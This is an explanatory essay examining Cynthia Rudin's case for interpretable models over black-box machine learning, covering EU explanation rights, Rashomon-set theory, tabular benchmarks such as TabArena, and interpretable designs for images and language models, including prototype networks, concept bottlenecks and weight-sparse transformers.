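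Such a ban would need rules for deciding when two models perform equally well. Suppose a black box detects 91% of cases of a disease and an interpretable model detects 90%. A regulator would have to decide whether the difference is real and, if so, whether it matters more than being able to check the reasoning. The outcome could also depend on how hard someone looked for an interpretable model, because failing to find an equally accurate one doesn't prove that none exists.

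Her weaker proposal would let organisations use a black box but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then see what they would gain from the black box, and the developer would have to at least try the alternative. But a company that wants to sell a black box has little reason to build a good competitor to it. Rudin complains elsewhere in the paper that researchers often tune rival methods poorly to make their own look better. She expects the risk of criticism to keep companies careful, but that works only if outsiders with access to the data, or an independent tester, can repeat the comparison.

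### What European law requires

European law gives people rights to information about some automated decisions, but it doesn't adopt either proposal. The General Data Protection Regulation, in force when Rudin wrote, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and it entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. Rudin objected that it was unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

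The Court of Justice of the European Union partly answered this in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, because the customer might not understand it. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

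The word "actually" should rule out an explanation that predicts the score from variables the system never used. The court was less strict about completeness, suggesting that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Rudin considers this kind of counterfactual explanation inadequate. The court also left open how a company would prove that its explanation of a deep network is faithful. These rules may change, since a separate proposal on data and privacy law was still going through the legislative process in mid-2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

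Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to explanation for decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems. It covers people who believe that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Such an explanation is more about the decision than the model, so a bank could describe how its staff used a credit score without describing how the system calculated it.

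| Rule | Main requirement | Is a black box allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin's ban | Use an interpretable model if one performs equally well | Only if no such model exists |
| Rudin's reporting duty | Report how accurate interpretable methods are | Yes |
| Data protection regulation | Explain how the system actually used the person's data | Yes, with an adequate explanation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes |

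Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether anyone can use it yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act that July, kept this date but postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, along with their main technical requirements, until 2 December 2027. A company could argue that no system officially counts as high-risk before then, so nobody can use the right yet. Someone seeking an explanation could answer that Article 86 refers to a list of systems that is already part of the Act. The amendment doesn't settle which reading is correct.

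One of the postponed requirements is closer to Rudin's concern. High-risk systems must be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Even after December 2027, the Act will generally apply to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. Providers and users of older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

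## Are interpretable models as accurate on tabular data?

Rudin's proposed ban would apply only where an interpretable model performs as well as the black box, so how widely it would apply depends on how often that happens. On tabular data, such as criminal records or loan applications, simple models often come close. But in a large 2025 benchmark, the best interpretable model ranked clearly below the leading black boxes.

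Rudin calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She says that when a table's columns have natural meanings and the data is well prepared, deep networks and other complex classifiers often do no better than much simpler ones. She allows that some high-stakes task might need a complete black box, but says she has never come across such a task.

Data preparation is an important part of Rudin's argument. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, where algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again. She concludes that interpretability can raise accuracy. That seems plausible, but someone can also train a black box on the corrected data.

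### Rules and points

One way to build an interpretable model is to penalise size during training. From a family of models F, such as all decision trees, the computer looks for the model f that minimises

(share of training examples that f gets wrong) + λ × size(f)

Size might be the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the training error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. For example, three rules with an error of 30.5% score 0.335, which is better than the 0.34 scored by four rules with an error of 30%.

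The best model is hard to find because the number of candidates is enormous. Older methods such as CART, from 1984, build a tree one split at a time and don't search for the best tree overall. CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, finds a list of if-then rules that provably minimises the objective. It uses mathematical results to discard large groups of lists without checking each one. On data from Broward County, Florida, it took less than a minute to produce this list for predicting arrest within two years:

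1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that this list has true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS on the Broward County data. That is a good reason to doubt that courts need COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence about black boxes made by machine learning.

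The list also has oddities that anyone can find by reading it. For example, it predicts arrest for a 22-year-old woman with three prior offences, but not for a 20-year-old woman with the same record.

RiskSLIM, another algorithm that Rudin describes, produces a score that people can add up by hand. Its model for arrest within three years of release gives one point for at least two prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for prior arrests under local ordinances, and one for release between the ages of 18 and 24. It subtracts a point for release at 40 or older. The total gives the risk:

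| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

These figures follow the formula 1/(1 + e^(1 − score)). A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, so the risk is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73.1%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

RiskSLIM chooses whole-number points between −10 and 10 that minimise the logistic loss plus λ times the number of variables used. Ten variables already give about 17 trillion combinations. Fitting an ordinary logistic regression and rounding its weights instead can throw away useful information. If three variables each have a weight of 0.4, all three round to zero, although together they would add 1.2 to the score.

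### Why a good simple model might exist

Rudin's theoretical argument uses the Rashomon set, which is the set of all models in a family that do almost as well as the best one. The name comes from a Kurosawa film in which four characters describe the same crimes very differently. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

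Here L is the average loss on the training data, f̂ is the model with the lowest loss, and θ is the extra loss that people are willing to accept. If the best model has 30% error and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model with up to 31% error.

A finite dataset often can't single out one best model, so many different models do about equally well. If the set of these models is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one, which is then both interpretable and accurate. This isn't guaranteed, because a large set could consist entirely of complicated models.

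To estimate that probability, Semenova and her co-authors suppose that the simple models are a random sample of all the models. If 1% of all models are in the Rashomon set, a sample of 459 has a 99% chance of including at least one model from the set, since the chance that all 459 fall outside it is 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or just under 0.01.

But the fractions they measured were far smaller. Even the sets they call large contained only about one in 10³⁹ or 10⁴⁰ of the decision trees up to seven splits deep. A random sample would need more than 10³⁹ trees to have a good chance of including one, but there are only about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four that use 20 yes/no variables. The fractions are tiny partly because most possible trees are absurd, for example with the wrong labels on their branches. Still, luck of this kind can't explain why small trees do well.

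Another version of the argument assumes that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model close to it and that models close to each other have similar losses, instead of treating simple models as a random sample. If both assumptions hold, some simple models must have nearly the best loss. This version is sounder, but its first assumption is most of what Rudin wants to show. The researchers acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify for real methods and datasets.

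### Noise and the tests of the theory

The theory therefore needs experimental support. Semenova and colleagues compared five algorithms on 38 public datasets, including logistic regression, CART and boosted trees, which add up many small trees that each correct errors left by the earlier ones. Wherever the Rashomon set was large, the five algorithms' accuracies were within about five percentage points of each other. The algorithms sometimes also performed alike when the measured set was small.

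Five points would be a quarter of the errors of a model that is wrong 20% of the time, so the difference is not small. But the result suggests trying several very different algorithms on a dataset, which takes little work. If they score about the same, it is probably worth searching for a simple model that matches them.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, propose a reason why large Rashomon sets are common. Many outcomes that people want to predict, such as whether someone will be arrested, depend partly on chance. Their argument has four steps:

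1. Noise in the labels makes a model's loss vary more from one example to the next.
2. Greater variation makes results on the training data a worse guide to results on new data.
3. An analyst notices the worse results on new data and switches to a simpler family of models.
4. In the simpler family, a larger fraction of the models are nearly as good as the best.

For example, the variance of a model's errors is e(1 − e), where e is its error rate. If the error rate is 10%, the variance is 0.09. Flipping 20% of the labels at random raises the error rate to 26% and the variance to about 0.19. Noise also narrows the gap between models. A second model with an error rate of 15% would rise to 29%, so the gap would shrink from five points to three.

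The researchers proved the first step for several kinds of noise and demonstrated the last one on 19 datasets. When they added noise to four real datasets, cross-validation, which tests each model on data held back from training, favoured shallower trees. These results support the proposed mechanism, but they don't show that the simple model is as accurate as the best black box on any particular task.

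In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) now says that very sparse models perform about as well as black boxes on most tabular datasets with noisy outcomes. She doesn't expect the same of tasks where chance plays almost no part in the right answer, such as recognising a chair in a photograph. The statistician Leo Breiman, who named the Rashomon effect, argued in 2001 that accurate models generally have to be complex. Rudin replies that he was comparing complex models with plain linear models and CART trees, which are not the best trees available.

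Her definition of "simple" is also fairly broad, covering anything that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, including generalised additive models. These fit a separate curve for each variable and add up the results, so the predicted risk of rearrest can fall steeply with age and then level off, whereas a plain linear model would be limited to a straight line.

### Listing almost every good tree

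Researchers can now list the good trees for a dataset instead of arguing that they probably exist. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds nearly all the sparse decision trees in a Rashomon set. At each possible split, PRAXIS quickly estimates the errors and size of the tree it could build from there, and drops the split if the estimate exceeds the allowed limit. Otherwise, it explores both branches, and allows more errors on one side if it finds a better solution on the other.

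On datasets where an exact method could list all the trees, PRAXIS found at least 98% of them on average. For a dataset with 5,000 rows and 472 yes/no variables, PRAXIS took 35 seconds, while an exact method took more than 34 hours.

If one good tree relies on a shortcut, such as which hospital a patient attended, a doctor can look through the other good trees for one that doesn't. But two equally good trees may give the same person different answers, and someone has to justify the choice between them. Rudin sees the variety as an advantage because it lets experts pick the model that makes most sense to them.

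However, PRAXIS doesn't show whether trees are as accurate as black boxes. It measures each tree against the best sparse tree, so a dataset could have a million trees that are good by this measure but all do worse than boosted trees. The main experiments compare PRAXIS only with other ways of searching for trees.

### A benchmark of 51 tables

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct comparison in *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent realistic prediction tasks. *Position* (2026) counts among them 30 tasks with two possible answers, eight with more than two, and 13 with a numerical answer.

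The most accurate interpretable model tested was the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It is an additive model that uses boosting to learn a curve for each variable and can also include terms for pairs of variables. People can plot each part to see how much it adds to the score.

The table shows results for models after the researchers tuned their settings and averaged several versions of each. Elo rates models by their head-to-head results, as in chess. A lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss. The last column shows how much lower, on average, the error of the best method on each dataset was than the listed model's.

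| Model | Type | Elo | Gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 1489 | 7.6% |
| TabPFNv2 | pretrained network | 1414 | 8.3% |
| EBM | interpretable | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | average of many trees | 1201 | 14.9% |
| Linear model | interpretable | 919 | 30.6% |

These ratings imply that the EBM would beat LightGBM on about one dataset in five. The EBM did better than the random forest, which is also a black box, and far better than the linear model. TabPFNv2's rating understates its strength, because it could run on only 33 of the datasets and the researchers used a basic random forest's scores for the rest. On those 33, which each had at most 10,000 training examples, it outperformed the other models by a large margin.

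This is the best evidence here against a broad reading of Rudin's claim, since the gap appears across many real tables. But TabArena included no optimised sparse trees, rule lists or point scores, which are her favourite models. It also used fixed datasets without extra preparation, the kind of comparison she objects to. One of the TabArena researchers helped create RealMLP, and two helped create TabPFNv2.

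The EBM in the table is also harder to read than a single EBM because it averages several versions. With tuning alone, its rating was 1236, but that rating also comes from models averaged over eight divisions of the training data. The results are from 2025, and newer pretrained models may have changed the ranking.

Some researchers who build interpretable models also expect a trade-off. In *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) write that people often have to choose between interpretable models with limited performance and black boxes. They give no measurements, so their claim is mainly evidence that some researchers in Rudin's own field disagree with her.

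### When the gap matters

The gaps in the table are relative, so they can look larger than they are. For tasks with two possible answers, TabArena defines error as 1 minus the AUC, the ranking measure that many of the medical studies used. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.800 on such a task and the average gaps apply exactly, the best method would have an AUC of about 0.829, LightGBM 0.813 and the linear model 0.753.

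Whether a difference of 0.013 matters depends on the decision. A company that screens millions of card payments for fraud might save a lot of money with a slightly better ranking, and a mistaken alert is usually easy to correct. In a parole hearing, letting the prisoner check the calculation for wrong entries may matter more than a slightly better ranking. A hospital might accept a less readable model if it still detected more cases of a deadly disease in actual use.

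TabArena doesn't test whether a black box's advantage would persist under distribution shift. Erickson and colleagues left such shifts for future work and included only datasets where a random split into training and test data is appropriate. They excluded 68 otherwise suitable datasets for this kind of reason, for example because the test data should come from a later period. With a random split, a shortcut that works on the training data can also work on the test data, so part of a black box's lead could come from spurious correlations that a simpler model can't use.

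Such a shortcut can lower performance by much more than the gap between models. When Zech and colleagues tested their pneumonia network on X-rays from Indiana, its AUC fell by 0.116, about nine times the difference between the EBM and LightGBM in the example. The tasks are very different, so the comparison is rough.

### Do people understand simple models better?

All of this assumes that people can use a simple model. Rudin supports the preference for sparse models by citing research suggesting that people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. That research is a reason to keep models short, but it didn't test whether people understand them.

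Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this more directly in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). They asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw how the model calculated the price, while others saw only its estimate. People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were better at predicting its estimates. However, there was no significant difference in how closely they followed those estimates when the model was right.

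Seeing how the model worked also made people worse at noticing its large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers suggest that the extra detail overloaded them. The participants were not property experts, and a judge or doctor with more time and training might do better. But the result weakens the assumption that people will catch a model's errors if they can see how it works.

The models that are easiest to read also did not do best in TabArena. An EBM for a table with 30 columns can have 30 curves, plus terms for pairs of variables. A doctor can inspect any one curve or term, but working out a patient's risk in their head would be much harder than with a five-line point score.

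## Can models of images and language be made interpretable, and does that expose shortcuts?

People can check whether each curve in an additive model makes sense. Rich Caruana and colleagues did this in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), with a model that used the records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients to predict who would die. One term lowered the estimated risk for patients with asthma, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Patients with asthma had usually gone straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the score to decide who could go home might have sent away people who needed intensive care.

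Testing on held-out records would not have revealed the problem, because those records contained the same pattern. Doctors could find the problem by reading the model, and the researchers could then edit the term. The readable model was also no less accurate than a random forest, with an AUC of about 0.86 against 0.85.

Unlike a table column such as "asthma", a pixel means almost nothing by itself, so a curve for each pixel would not help explain an image model. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, a paper from Rudin's group, accept that deep networks are far better at classifying images than traditional interpretable models. Researchers therefore usually keep a deep network for the early steps and make only the last steps interpretable.

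### "This looks like that"

Rudin and her colleagues introduced one such design in *This Looks Like That* (2019). A prototype network compares parts of a new picture with parts of pictures it was trained on. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, describe the steps:

1. A deep network turns the picture into a grid, with a list of numbers for each region.
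2. Each class has a few prototypes, which are lists of the same length. The network measures the squared distance d² between each prototype and every region.
3. It converts the smallest distance for each prototype into a similarity, log(d² + 1) − log(d² + ε), where ε is a tiny constant.
4. It multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class.

During training, the procedure regularly replaces each prototype with the closest matching region from a training picture of its class, so a person can see where every prototype came from.

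Suppose ε is 0.0001, and a new picture closely matches a cow's head (d² = 0.01) but not a camel's hump (d² = 1). The similarities are 4.6 and 0.7. If the "cow" score weights the first by 1 and the second by −0.5, the total is about 4.3. The explanation is that this part of the picture looks like that cow's head, and the match added 4.6 to the score.

On photographs of 200 bird species, the original prototype networks were between about 3.5 percentage points less accurate and 3 points more accurate than ordinary networks of the same types, so any loss in accuracy was modest.

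The explanation "this looks like that" can mislead, because the network measures similarity between lists of numbers that a black box produced, and two regions can be close by that measure without looking alike to a person. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) by changing a picture almost invisibly so that a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's stomach.

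A prototype can also mislead when the match looks sensible. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, a model could identify the hospital from most individual regions of an X-ray. A prototype network trained on those images could match two patches of lung because they came from the same hospital, while a doctor would see only that they looked similar.

### Concepts between the image and the answer

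A concept bottleneck model uses named concepts instead of picture parts. A deep network first estimates each concept on a list that people have chosen, such as "black wings" or "narrowed joint". A simple second model, often a weighted sum, then predicts the answer from those estimates alone. Training requires labels for every concept as well as for the answer.

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). On the bird photographs, a bottleneck trained all at once had an error rate of about 20%, compared with 17 to 18% for ordinary networks. Training the two stages separately raised the error rate to about 24%. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck predicted the severity of arthritis slightly better than an ordinary network.

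A doctor who disagrees with a concept can correct it and immediately see the new answer. Lee and colleagues report that such corrections significantly improved predictions for knee X-rays. They add that concept lists compiled by experts transfer poorly to other tasks, and sometimes to other datasets for the same task.

The list of named concepts may also leave out information the task requires. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models designed to be interpretable, describes hybrid models that add a side channel for the missing information. The side channel recovers accuracy, but part of the answer then bypasses the named concepts.

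Even without a side channel, a concept's value can carry information that its name doesn't mention. Researchers call this concept leakage. Suppose a bottleneck for cows and camels includes the concept "has four legs", which is true of both animals and so can't help to tell them apart. The network reports 0.95 for pictures with grass and 0.85 for pictures with sand. Anyone who reads these values will see "four legs: yes" and agree. But if the second stage calculates

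score for "cow" = 100 × (four legs − 0.90)

the score is +5 on grass and −5 on sand. The model is using the background shortcut, and every concept it reports is correct.

Rounding each concept to yes or no would remove the leak in this example, but it discards genuine uncertainty and can lower accuracy. Training the second stage on the true concept labels also avoids rewarding such a rule. Some of the extra accuracy of the bird model trained all at once may therefore be due to leakage.

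### Comparing the left breast with the right

Mirai is a deep network that estimates a woman's risk of developing breast cancer from her mammograms. Jon Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2024) built AsymMirai, which keeps Mirai's early layers but estimates risk only from differences between the left and right breasts. A radiologist can see where the largest difference is.

They tested both models on more than 200,000 mammograms. AsymMirai had an AUC of 0.79 for cancer within one year and 0.66 within five years, compared with 0.84 and 0.71 for Mirai. These results show that a very simple comparison accounts for much of Mirai's performance. But a gap of 0.05 could mean a substantial number of missed cancers in a large screening programme, so the results don't support the idea that the readable model is always as good.

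This design might also prevent some shortcuts. The same machine usually images both breasts, so much of its signature should cancel out when the model compares them, but a mark on only one side, such as a clip left by a biopsy, would not. As with the other designs, the early layers remain a black box, so a radiologist can see where two regions differ but not necessarily what the network measured there.

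### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

Guide Labs applied the bottleneck idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Julius Adebayo, who led the study in which explanations often failed to reveal planted cues, supervised the project. The company builds such models, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

Madsen and colleagues first needed text labelled with concepts. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and software merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, from broad themes to narrow technical topics. A smaller model then labelled the training text, about 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

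Like other language models, Steerling-8B turns its input into a list of numbers, h, before it chooses a token. A concept layer then splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, and u is a similar sum for about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learned by itself. The residual, ε, is what remains. The final step is linear, so a token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one token.

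Suppose the word "milk" gets a score of 5, made up of 3 from named concepts such as "dairy farming", 1.5 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the residual. A reader can see all three amounts. The paper's measure of how much the concepts contribute counts both named and unnamed ones, so this example scores (3 + 1.5)/5, or 90%, although the named concepts account for only 60%. Steerling-8B scored 88% on this measure before instruction training and 89% afterwards, so the share from named concepts must be smaller.

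Madsen and colleagues write that "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". The concept layer holds about 4% of the parameters, and an ordinary transformer computes how active each concept is. If the word "grass" were enough to activate a concept called "cattle", the report would show that "cattle" raised the score for "milk", but not that "grass" had activated "cattle". The model can also score its input words, but it does so with integrated gradients, which Adebayo's team tested on images. Leakage is also possible, and the paper gives the example of a "sports" concept that carries information about gender.

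The paper measures interpretability in four ways, none of which tests for shortcuts. The measures cover how well the model detects concepts, how separate the named and unnamed parts are, how much the concepts contribute, and whether each concept's direction points towards related words.

### What the concept layer costs

The researchers trained models with and without the concept layer across three orders of magnitude of computing power to test whether the layer increases loss more in larger models. They conclude that it causes a small, fixed shift. The results suggest that the increase in loss doesn't grow quickly with scale, but they are hard to interpret more precisely. Taken literally, the fitted curves imply that models with the layer would eventually have a lower loss than models without it, because they improve faster with scale. The researchers attribute this faster improvement to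 their smallest models, where the concept layer was larger than the rest of the network and held back performance.

They also compared the full-sized model with other open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. The table gives average benchmark scores.

| Stage | Steerling-8B | Average of the others | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training | 51.6 | 57.8 | 67.3 |
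| After instruction training | 33.6 | 45.4 | 55.4 |

Steerling-8B was about 11% below the average before instruction training, close to the paper's figure of "approximately 10%". After instruction training, it was 26% below on a different set of benchmarks. The other models also used different training data, so neither gap measures how much the concepts alone reduce performance. A better test would compare Steerling-8B with a second 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same text without the concept layer.

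A smaller experiment provides more direct evidence of a trade-off. When the researchers removed the residual, so that everything had to pass through the concepts, the model lost enough ability that they kept the residual.

### Language models with most weights set to zero

OpenAI researchers tried to make the calculations themselves readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), they trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many units, as happens in superposition.

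The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or double quotation mark should close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do it. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same loss. The circuit for quotation marks needed only nine connections. One unit detected a quotation mark, another recorded its type, and a later component copied the type to the end.

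Another circuit revealed a flaw much like a shortcut. The model had to close a list of numbers with one bracket, or with two if the list was inside another list. It averaged an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and compared the result with a threshold, when it should have counted the brackets that were still open.

Suppose the signal is 1 for an open bracket and 0 for anything else. After ten tokens, a simple list has an average of 1/10 and a nested list 2/10, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average is 2/40, or 0.05, and the model treats it as a simple list. The researchers predicted this failure from the circuit and then confirmed it in the full model. Longer lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, so studying an interpretable model helped find a fault in models that are hard to interpret.

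This is strong evidence that readable calculations can expose a rule nobody had suspected. But the researchers studied only three of the tasks by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each circuit. They describe weight-sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and use, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Weight-sparse models are also still hard to keep readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

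Researchers also disagree about whether such circuits are faithful to the full network. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) cites a critique titled *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. A small circuit can give the right answers by a method the full network doesn't use, as the 85 sub-networks for XOR showed. The bracket circuit is more convincing because researchers used it to correctly predict a new failure.

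Neither Guide Labs nor OpenAI has shown that its design works in a model as capable as the strongest ones of late 2026. In the comparison, Steerling-8B did worse than most of its competitors, which were small models from 2023 to 2025.

### Prototype networks learn shortcuts too

The bracket model had a readable design but still learned a bad rule. Tests on images also show that readable designs don't prevent shortcuts, although they can make some easier to find and remove.

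Bontempelli and colleagues added coloured squares to the training pictures of three bird species, with a different colour for each species. Prototype networks learned the squares as prototypes and did much worse on test pictures without them. In the researchers' repair method, ProtoPDebug, a person marks the prototypes that show something irrelevant, and further training penalises the network for using anything similar. With one marked example per square, the network did as well as one trained on pictures without the squares.

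Natural backgrounds were harder to handle. On five species, the first prototypes included branches and sky. After a person rejected the branches for one species, the network learned a chain that also appeared in that species' pictures. Every prototype was acceptable after two rounds of corrections. The average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.62, though the score for one species fell slightly.

They also trained a prototype network on the COVID-19 X-rays that DeGrave and colleagues had used to expose shortcuts. It learned irrelevant marks too. On X-rays from other sources, several rounds of corrections raised its F1 score from 0.26 to 0.54, a large improvement but still a poor result. If F1 is calculated for the COVID-19 class, as is usual, labeling every X-ray positive would score about 0.51.

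### Removing a prototype without retraining

Retraining after every correction is slow, so Donnelly and colleagues developed a faster method. They keep the prototypes fixed and approximate the Rashomon set for the final layer. If w* is the best set of weights, the weights w in the Rashomon set approximately satisfy

½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ δ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and δ is the extra loss that people will accept. The solutions form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with many dimensions. To remove a prototype, the program looks for a point inside the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero. If there is none, it warns the user that the model can't do without the prototype.

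The researchers added coloured squares to the training pictures of 100 bird species and asked 31 people without special training to remove the prototypes that focused on the squares. On average, people removed 81 prototypes in 34 minutes, and accuracy fell by only 0.5 percentage points. This shows that people who aren't experts can repair such a model, at least when they are told what to look for and the shortcut is easy to see. The number of prototypes removed varied widely (standard deviation 45), so some people probably missed many or removed good ones.

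A test on skin lesions was more realistic. The researchers judged that ten of the model's 21 prototypes either responded to areas outside the lesion or repeated another prototype. They removed nine, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program warned against removing the tenth, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

Donnelly and colleagues present this as a success, because the warning prevented a large loss of accuracy. It is also a reason to worry about the model, because much of its accuracy depended on the tenth prototype, which seemed to depend on something irrelevant. The program guarantees only that performance on the training data stays close to the best, and a shortcut can be essential to that performance. The design did help, since an ordinary network could have the same dependence without giving anyone a prototype to question. But the doctors using it would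 still need new images to find out whether the model works without the suspicious cue.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Some models combine a network that detects concepts with human-written rules that turn those concepts into an answer. Even if the rules are perfect, the network may attach the wrong meaning to a concept. Emanuele Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023).

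For example, suppose a self-driving car has to stop for a pedestrian or a red light, but its training data show only whether it should stop. A network that mistakes every pedestrian for a red light, and every red light for a pedestrian, will always give the right answer. The mistake matters if someone reuses these concepts in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency but must stop for pedestrians.

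| Scene | Car, correct concepts | Car, swapped concepts | Ambulance, correct concepts | Ambulance, swapped concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green light, no pedestrian | Go | Go | Go | Go |
| Green light, pedestrian | Stop | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Red light, no pedestrian | Stop | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Red light, pedestrian | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |

More training pictures of the same kind won't fix this, because the swapped concepts already fit every one of them. The labels don't determine what each concept should mean, which is a different problem from a spurious correlation.

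A person could find the swap by comparing the reported concepts with a few pictures, which would be impossible with a network that outputs only "stop" or "go". Labelling the concepts in some training pictures would prevent the swap, but it doesn't guarantee that the network detects each concept from the right features. If most pedestrians in the training pictures are on zebra crossings, the network may use the stripes to detect them. To find that out, someone has to test the pedestrian detector on people crossing elsewhere, as they would with any other network.
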